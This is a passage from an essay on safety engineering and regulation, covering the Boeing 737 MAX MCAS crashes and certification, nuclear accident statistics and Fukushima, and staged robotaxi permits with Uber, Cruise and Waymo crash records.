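On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia took off with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the crew how to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but didn't mention the stabilizer or the cutout switches.

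A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered all but the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

On 10 March 2019, just after take-off, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began reading about 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that they later turned the power back on. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people aboard died.

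### How a dangerous failure became a "major" one

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Boeing expected pilots to notice the movement at once, correct it with the switches on the control wheel, and cut the power if it continued.

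To check this, Boeing had pilots in a simulator respond to a stabilizer that moved by itself, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the same bad reading also triggered the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to identify the dangerous problem amid several misleading warnings. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as the aircraft's designers and regulators expected.

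Boeing's reasoning was close to circular. The severity class is supposed to determine how much protection a system needs, but Boeing counted the pilots' response as protection when it chose the class. This led to a milder class, which required less of every other kind of protection.

A "major" failure is allowed to happen once in 100,000 flight hours. If a false activation can destroy the aircraft, crashes stay within the limit of one in a billion flight hours only if crews recover at least 9,999 times out of 10,000. Three crews faced a false activation on the flights that the NTSB examined, and the only one that recovered had a third pilot to help. Three flights are too few to estimate a recovery rate, but two failures in three attempts would be extremely unlikely if crews really failed only once in 10,000 times.

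The FAA also asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traced part of the problem to an assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 0.27 degrees a second. That allowed about one degree of movement in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome, but 2.7 degrees in ten seconds.

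The panel found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times. Part of the guidance dated from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and the panel doubted that pilots still watch more reliable equipment so closely. This automation creep had made the reaction time assumed in the safety calculation less reliable, as well as making pilots less attentive. Boeing also had its own evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic".

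### How MCAS grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled badly as it neared a stall at low speed. In March 2016 it therefore extended MCAS to low speeds and increased the furthest the system could move the stabilizer in a single movement from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had reassessed the hazards in a simulator after this change and kept them in the same class. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version of the software after the high-speed one. Boeing had concluded that high speed was the critical case, so it didn't update the safety assessment. It also reasoned that repeated false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft after each.

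Boeing missed the danger in another analysis because it considered only the worst case. It had studied what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working while the other gave a false reading. Because it had already rated that combination catastrophic, it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But a false reading from one sensor alone was far more likely, and MCAS had made that failure much more dangerous.

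In a less common range of flight conditions, Boeing did class a false activation as "hazardous", which limited false activations to one in 10 million hours. But it assumed that an aircraft would be in that range only a thousandth of the time, so it allowed the system to fail once in 10,000 hours. The panel objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating how reliable a system had to be.

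### Competition, training costs and delegated checks

Boeing was under pressure to match the A320neo, a fuel-efficient airliner from its rival Airbus. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is more critical of Boeing than the technical reviews are, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

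Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without costly simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the removal learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

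Cost also limited other safeguards. Boeing cut 2,000 hours from an electronics testing programme in 2012. The next year its managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because it might have required simulator training. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, would be impractical and too expensive to install.

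The FAA might have caught the mistake if it had examined MCAS closely. But regulators everywhere delegate some of their checks to manufacturers, and the FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the MAX on its behalf. It initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans, and later delegated more. The Boeing organisation that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

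The Joint Authorities Technical Review didn't consider extensive delegation unsafe as long as the FAA stayed closely involved, but for MCAS the FAA didn't. It originally kept responsibility for the safety documents, then delegated it without understanding how much the system had changed. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The failure to label MCAS safety-critical also weakened the review that might have corrected that mistake. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the label would have attracted more scrutiny from the FAA.

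The investigators differ on how far this was an honest mistake. The NTSB found Boeing's assumptions about pilots consistent with FAA guidance, and the panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in treating the MAX as a variant of the older 737. The committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of them to stand trial. Both explanations weaken the argument that extra caution makes up for uncorrected errors, since a company can misjudge a hazard in good faith and still have a financial reason not to look again.

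### Between the crashes

After the first crash, the FAA had a chance to correct the fault in every 737 MAX. Nine days later it ordered airlines to add flight manual instructions for recognising the problem and cutting power to the stabilizer, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

In December 2018 an FAA risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. Because the estimate covered decades, it implied a fairly small chance of a crash in the months before the new software was ready. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said at a hearing that the analysis had assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. Even at that rate, if MCAS malfunctioned as often as a "major" failure is allowed to occur, crashes could have happened 100 times as often as the limit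 for catastrophic failures allows.

The written instructions were also a weak substitute for a safe design. After cutting electric power to the stabilizer, a crew has to move it by hand with a wheel, which the panel noted is harder to turn at high speed or when the aircraft is badly out of balance. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power before restoring the balance.

### What changed, and what the FAA still delegates

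After the second crash, the response was much stronger. China, the European Union and Canada were among the first to ground the MAX, and the FAA followed three days after the accident. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. In its review of Boeing's changes, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle rises too high. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

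The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. It limits what the FAA can delegate on new critical features until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond, and it sets penalties if managers pressure the employees who represent the FAA. In August 2024 the FAA updated its main rule on system failures, following advice an expert group gave in 2001.

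This is evidence for the reply, although the strongest safeguards came after 346 people had died. Aviation was also well placed to learn from the accidents. Flight recorders showed within days that the two crashes were alike. Every MAX had the same flaw, but the sensors failed one at a time, so regulators could ground the other aircraft before they crashed too. Regulators would not have that chance if a flaw made every copy of a system fail at once.

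One of the new safeguards soon came under pressure. The 2020 act required a modern alerting system on any airliner the FAA certified after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, so Congress exempted them but required other improvements to the whole MAX fleet in return.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 a month and sent more inspectors to the factory. In February an expert panel created by the 2020 act reported that Boeing employees who represented the FAA could still face retaliation for raising concerns.

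Boeing nevertheless keeps much of its delegated authority, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025. The FAA had itself issued the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX since 2019 and each new 787 since 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the MAX production cap to 42 a month. The FAA said the change to certification would free its inspectors to watch the aircraft being built. That may well be a better use of their time, since a missing bolt is easier to find before a wall panel covers it.

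## Nuclear power: fewer accidents and the extreme ones that remain

Nuclear power is one of the few industries where researchers have studied ordinary and extreme accidents separately. Costly accidents have become rarer since the 1970s, but two disasters account for most of the damage. In the later one, at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the plant's several layers of protection.

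### Layers of protection and calculated frequencies

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in its fuel is still decaying. If cooling stops for long enough, the fuel melts. Engineers call this core damage, and it may release radiation outside the plant.

Reactors rely on defence in depth, which means separate layers of protection that each work if the earlier ones fail. Good design and maintenance make faults rare. When a fault occurs, automatic systems shut the reactor down and emergency pumps cool the fuel, running on diesel generators if the grid fails. If the fuel melts anyway, a containment building holds in the radiation, and evacuation plans protect people nearby if the building leaks.

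Analysts then use probabilistic safety assessment to estimate how often all the layers would fail. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every safeguard against it fails. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, its generators fail one time in 1,000, and workers then fail to restore power in time one time in 10. That sequence would melt the fuel once in 200,000 years. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all such sequences.

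*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual limits on accident frequency. Core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation at an older reactor, and no more than once in 100,000 years at a new one. A large early release of radiation should be about ten times rarer.

That tenfold step is probably too small for a full offset. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, part of the fuel melted but the containment held. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Fukushima accident both spread radiation widely. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) estimates the cost at $10–25 billion for Three Mile Island, excluding later safety work at other plants, and $213–415 billion for each of the other two. Each release therefore cost roughly 9 to 40 times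 as much as the contained meltdown.

The calculated frequencies are also uncertain. The assessment for Leibstadt, a Swiss plant, covers 21,730 basic events, such as broken parts and human errors, but nobody can prove that such a list is complete. Between 2000 and 2010, the US regulator's models missed 30% of the significant near misses at American plants. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) criticizes another assumption, that the events that start accidents occur independently of the state of the safeguards. Poor maintenance, for example, could both cause a fault and disable the backup.

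Five commercial reactors have suffered core damage: one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 3,000 years of reactor operation, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* gives the industry's view that it has been very successful at avoiding such accidents, and counts three significant ones in over 18,500 reactor-years, or about one in 6,000. Even on this count, accidents have been more frequent than the limit for older reactors allows.

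### What the costs of accidents show

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) analysed 216 incidents and accidents from 1952 to 2014, at fuel factories and waste stores as well as reactors. Of these, 104 cost at least $20 million. The cost of each event included property damage, emergency response, cleanup, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. An early version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) describes the $6 million as a lower bound on the values that US agencies use.

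*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) reports that accidents costing over $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. The rate then settled at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one accident a year worldwide. After Three Mile Island, the median cost also fell to less than a third of its earlier level.

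The largest losses followed a different pattern. Chernobyl and Fukushima together made up 84% of the cost of all 216 events. For accidents after Three Mile Island, a Pareto distribution fitted the costs well. Under this formula, the share of accidents that cost more than *x* is

(*x* / *u*)^(−α),

where *u* is the smallest cost included, here $20 million, and α describes how quickly larger accidents become rarer. The estimate for α was 0.5 to 0.6. The table shows what a value of 0.55 implies for 1,000 accidents above $20 million.

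| Cost of each accident | Number of accidents | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million to $200 million | 718 | $44 billion |
| $200 million to $2 billion | 202 | $125 billion |
| $2 billion to $20 billion | 57 | $353 billion |
| $20 billion to $200 billion | 16 | $995 billion |

Each class of accident is ten times as costly as the one before but only about 3.5 times rarer, so its total cost is 2.8 times as high. These figures clearly fall short of a full offset, which would require α to be at least 1, meaning that accidents become at least ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost.

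We can't tell from the data whether nuclear power has a weak offset, because the data classify each accident by the harm it did rather than the harm it could have done.

The formula has no finite average when α is 1 or less, so the expected loss depends heavily on the assumed maximum cost of an accident. In the 2015 version, the expected worldwide loss was about $1.5 billion a year if nothing could cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if an accident could cost ten times as much.

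Some of the largest accidents may be worse than even this formula predicts. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette call these "dragon kings", outliers that seem to come from a different process. In the radiation data, four accidents stood apart from the rest, perhaps because failures multiply once an accident gets past a certain point. But the comparison used only 15 events, and the cost data provided weaker evidence. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concluded that the largest nuclear accidents were dragon kings, though it notes that its tests lost power when they included more of the smaller events.

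### Problems with the data, and newer estimates

The dataset was drawn partly from newspapers and press releases, so it surely missed many small events. The researchers think the industry started reporting more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would have lowered the median cost even without better safety. Their forecast of a 50% chance of a loss at least that large every 60 to 150 years leaves out improvements made after Fukushima, so it describes the older fleet. Even for that fleet, they warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty" in the 2015 version.

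Two of the three researchers, Wheatley and Sornette, later helped build a larger database from mostly official sources, covering 870 events at civilian facilities. Wheatley and colleagues describe its quality as much higher than that of the earlier one. The three big accidents still account for about 80% of the total cost, which supports the finding that a few disasters dominate.

The new database gives less support to the claim that extreme losses emerged only after 1979. It puts the cost of Three Mile Island at $110–225 billion, because it includes $100–200 billion for safety improvements that the accident prompted at other plants. By this estimate, Three Mile Island, the last big accident of the earlier period, cost roughly half as much as Chernobyl or Fukushima, rather than a small fraction. The paper notes that one could fairly leave out these improvements, since they were useful. Costs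 also depend on political decisions. Replacing the electricity from Japanese reactors that stopped running after Fukushima accounts for $100–150 billion of that accident's estimated cost.

Near misses test the safeguards better than meltdowns do because they are far more common. For each one, analysts estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. If 1,000 reactor-years produced 50 near misses, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage, the implied rate of core damage would be one per 20,000 reactor-years.

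Using this method, Wheatley and colleagues estimated that core damage became about a hundred times less likely at US reactors after Three Mile Island, with a recent frequency below one in 10,000 years. This suggests that stronger safeguards greatly reduced severe failures, and it is the best nuclear evidence for the reply from extra caution. But they warn that the method may miss rare events beyond what a plant's designers planned for, such as the Fukushima tsunami.

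In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) found a Pareto distribution and a separate group of extreme events among near misses too. They attribute 95% of the risk to external causes. They calculate that if new designs dealt with those causes, an accident on the scale of Fukushima would happen about once in 300 years worldwide.

### How one wave disabled Fukushima

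The Fukushima Daiichi plant had six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed it in the 1960s for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, based on one that had reached a nearby port in 1960. By 2009 TEPCO had raised the figure to 6.1 metres. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the sea, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

TEPCO also had a much higher estimate. In 2002 a government panel warned that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the coast. TEPCO applied this assumption to the plant in 2008 and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. A sea wall would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the question further and didn't strengthen the plant in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011.

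Four days later an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down and the backup generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site and knocked out seawater pumps, switchboards and all but one of the working generators. The remaining generator supplied reactors 5 and 6, but reactors 1, 2 and 3 lost cooling and melted down. Hydrogen from reactor 3 then travelled through shared exhaust pipes and blew up the building of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core.

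This was a common-cause failure because all the layers meant to cool the reactors relied on equipment that the same water could reach. Extra generators in the same basements would therefore have added almost no protection, as in the earlier calculation for checks with a shared blind spot. The tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres to the south, but one of its four outside power lines survived. That line and skilful work by the staff prevented a meltdown.

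Earlier near misses had shown that backups could fail together. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* describes a night in 1985 when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost both its main and auxiliary supplies of cooling water amid twelve equipment malfunctions. In 1999 high tide and strong winds flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and cut some of its power supplies. The reactors survived, and France improved its flood protection. Wheatley and colleagues call the flood a forerunner of Fukushima.

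People still disagree about whether TEPCO should have acted on its 2008 estimate. In 2012, investigators for Japan's parliament called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster". But in 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, after lower courts found that the estimate was too unreliable for the executives to have foreseen such a tsunami. Even an uncertain estimate might have justified watertight doors or a generator on higher ground, which would probably have cost much less than a sea wall.

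After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced its regulator and required reactors to pass stricter checks before restarting. American plants bought portable pumps and generators that can cool a reactor if the built-in equipment fails. As with the 737 MAX, some of the most useful safeguards were added only after the disaster they could have prevented.

### What happens when the owner can't pay

A reactor's owner, like the company with the accounts agent, can cause far more damage than it can pay for. If a $50 million sea wall removes a one-in-1,000 chance of a $200 billion accident, it saves society an expected $200 million. But an owner with only $20 billion to lose saves an expected $20 million, which is less than the wall costs.

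In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed judgment-proof firms, which can't pay the full damages a court might award. If a firm spends *x* on care and *p*(*x*) is the resulting chance of an accident, the best level of spending for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *L* is the full loss. A firm with assets *A* smaller than *L* will instead minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. Once the possible loss exceeds *A*, making the accident ten times worse gives the firm no further financial reason to be careful.

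American law also limits liability directly. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all such owners contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more. According to the 2018 database, Fukushima caused $64–115 billion of harm to public health and the wider economy, so the American fund would have covered between a seventh and a quarter of it.

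Removing the cap on liability wouldn't solve the problem. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but TEPCO couldn't pay for Fukushima, and the government took control of the company in 2012. In a 2015 study, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette suggested making operators put up money in advance through a bond.

Owners have other reasons to be careful, since a meltdown destroys an expensive plant. The shared American fund also gives each owner a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants. After Three Mile Island, the US industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. But these incentives don't grow in proportion to the harm, so regulators have to require protection that an owner wouldn't choose to buy.

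### When extra safeguards backfire

Added safeguards can also create new dangers. The designers of Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, added metal plates to help prevent an accident if its fuel melted. In 1966 a piece broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan discussed such effects and asked whether hiring more guards would make nuclear sites safer. More guards make it harder for outsiders to attack, but each guard could also help a thief from inside. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one who would. With 100 guards, the chance is almost 10%.

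Sagan also warned that people make less effort when they think somebody else will catch a problem. Suppose one inspector working alone finds 90% of faults. If a second inspector joins and each then finds only 60%, together they find 84%, even if they miss faults independently, so adding the second inspector has made the plant less safe.

A backup may also encourage managers to take more risk, such as keeping a reactor running with a fault because they expect the spare equipment to work. Sagan wasn't arguing against all redundancy. Two inspectors who each find 80% of faults would together find 96% if their misses were independent. But a company has to measure how people behave after adding a safeguard, because multiplying the old failure rates could be badly misleading.

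### Faster licences and AI's demand for power

Technology companies' demand for large amounts of electricity for AI data centres has added to the pressure to build reactors quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on reactor licences within 18 months. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, he also opened the way for the Energy and Defense departments to authorize reactors on federal land. These reactors could supply military sites and AI data centres, and the NRC would have no direct role in approving them.

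In March 2026 the NRC approved an optional licensing route for advanced reactors. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that this route makes calculated accident risk central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and how a plant should plan for emergencies. Under the older routes, calculated risk mostly supplemented detailed requirements. The new route gives designers useful freedom, but it relies more on calculations that have failed to anticipate real near misses, and advanced reactors have little operating history to check those calculations against.

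In October the NRC decided to let companies reuse test data from government reactor projects in their applications. In November it published deadlines for hearings in which outsiders challenge a licence. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports limits of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the complexity of the case. Hearings can now begin before NRC staff finish their technical review.

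Supporters say the old process wasted time on matters unrelated to safety. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the largest US nuclear operator, Constellation, complained of "answering silly questions, not the important ones". Delay can also do harm if it keeps fossil fuel plants running. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the expected cost of nuclear accidents at about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times lower than the external costs of fossil fuels. The NRC says its new rules do not change safety standards or its duty to review each application independently.

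Critics doubt that the NRC will have enough experienced people to do this. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House proposal to cut almost 200 more jobs. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". Opponents of the rule on reusing data included the Union of Concerned Scientists, and some opponents feared that secrecy around military projects would weaken civilian oversight.

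AI may relieve some of this pressure. In an Energy Department test, an AI tool turned a safety analysis into a 208-page draft licence document in one day. A team normally needs four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* (Smith, 2026) reports that the tool also flagged missing information. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets a job perhaps 70–90% of the way there, and that the expert is still responsible for checking the result (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026).

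The NRC uses AI too. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) describes an internal chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, that answers employees' questions from NRC documents. Officials say experts always check the output of such tools. These checks will be harder to maintain if applications arrive faster while experienced reviewers leave, and automation creep could weaken them further. If applicants and reviewers rely on similar models, they may overlook the same errors.

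The accident record won't soon show whether faster licensing has made reactors less safe. By the rule of three, the roughly 95 reactors in the United States would have to run for more than 300 years without core damage to show that such damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A quicker test would be to plant known errors in draft applications and count how many the reviewers find.

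## Robotaxis: staged permits and failures shared by a whole fleet

Robotaxis are taxis that drive themselves. Unlike a nuclear plant, a robotaxi service can start with a few cars on a few quiet streets. Cars run by Waymo, the market leader, seem to injure far fewer people than human drivers do. But a software flaw in one Waymo car is usually in all of them, and in November 2026 California barred the whole fleet from its freeways.

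### How the stages work

California grades robotaxi permits by how much a company lets its cars do without a human, whereas airliner rules grade each failure by the harm it could do. A company first tests with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. It needs a second permit to test without one, and a third, for "deployment", to open the cars to the public. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that a company must drive at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the car, its software and its operations are safe.

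According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, but only six have received permits to test without one.

Companies also expand gradually from place to place. Waymo won California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018 and kept its driverless cars to five towns around its headquarters (Hawkins, 2018). It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began carrying passengers on freeways only in November 2025.

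California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required similar reports since 2021. NHTSA can also press a company to recall its cars, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. California's strongest threat is to suspend a company's permit.

### Uber and Cruise

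In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. They describe Waymo as cautious and successful, Cruise as more aggressive and less safe, and Uber's self-driving unit as notoriously lax. Cruise and Uber both left the business. Critics have often accused the fourth company, Tesla, of using its customers as test subjects, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave its fate open.

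In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was being tested with a safety driver aboard, the stage that should have been safest. The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as other things including a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never identified that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, to step in.

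Uber had originally put two employees in each car but had cut this to one some months earlier. Automation creep had weakened the safety drivers' oversight, even though their job existed only to prevent it, and the NTSB criticised the company for doing too little to keep them attentive.

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, got further. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had designed this behaviour for safety, and it is sensible after most minor crashes, but it made this one much worse. The woman survived with serious injuries.

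When Cruise employees met regulators the next day, they already knew about the dragging. Cruise later hired investigators, who found that the employees had tried to show the dragging with a video of the crash instead of describing it aloud, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it received the full footage ten days after meeting Cruise. On 24 October it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report, and that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

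Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these failures. They are probably right about Cruise, because it never restarted its paid driverless service. The evidence on Uber is weaker, because the company kept its self-driving unit for more than two and a half years after the crash and sold it during a pandemic that had badly damaged its main business.

Money could also explain much of the pattern. General Motors said that expanding Cruise would take too much time and capital in an increasingly competitive market. Argo AI, a rival backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 without any comparable crash, after its owners stopped funding it. Alphabet could afford many years of slow testing, which would have made Waymo both safer and more likely to survive. Four companies are too few to separate these explanations.

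Even the claim that Cruise had worse results is hard to check, because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, examined the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and finds 50 involving Cruise cars and 89 involving Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, the researchers couldn't calculate its crash rate.

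Cruise's collapse is also better evidence for regulation than for market forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to matter most. Customers hadn't abandoned Cruise when a state agency, having seen the whole video, took away its permits three weeks after the crash.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo publishes its own comparison of its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in those areas with no human driver. The table converts Waymo's percentages into approximate numbers of crashes. Waymo gives its confidence intervals in charts, but the ranges here come from a simpler calculation that treats the human crash rate as exact.

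| Outcome | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 was serious, compared with about one in 61 for Waymo. Waymo's figure is shaky because it rests on only three serious crashes, but it is consistent with the reply from extra caution. Waymo's cars avoid severe crashes even better than minor ones, perhaps because they don't speed and have no drunk drivers. Rear-end collisions fell least, by 48%, and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

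The figures count every crash, whoever caused it, and Waymo takes its crash data from reports to NHTSA that outsiders can check. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. They adjust the human crash rate for where in each city the cars drive, but not for the time of day. Some of the cars are also empty between rides, when a crash can't injure anyone aboard. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

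IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion, though it found a smaller effect. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than the human rate, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

Insurance claims are another check, because they don't depend on anyone judging which crashes a driver would have reported. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain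 little of the difference.

None of this settles whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was probably no higher than the American rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To estimate a rate that low to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

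Waymo has now almost reached the smaller figure, but not without a death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. At RAND's rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about three deaths on average over Waymo's distance, and a 20% chance of one or none. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. It has also changed its software many times, so the miles don't all test the system now on the road.

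### When every car has the same flaw

Suppose, for illustration, that once in 20 years a faulty update made 800 robotaxis crash seriously on the same day. That would average 40 serious crashes a year, about as many as Waymo's cars now seem to prevent while driving roughly 200 million miles a year. The average benefit would disappear, but five years of data would have a 77% chance of including no such day. Nobody has shown that Waymo's software contains a flaw like this, but smaller shared failures have happened repeatedly, and most caused no crash that the averages would count.

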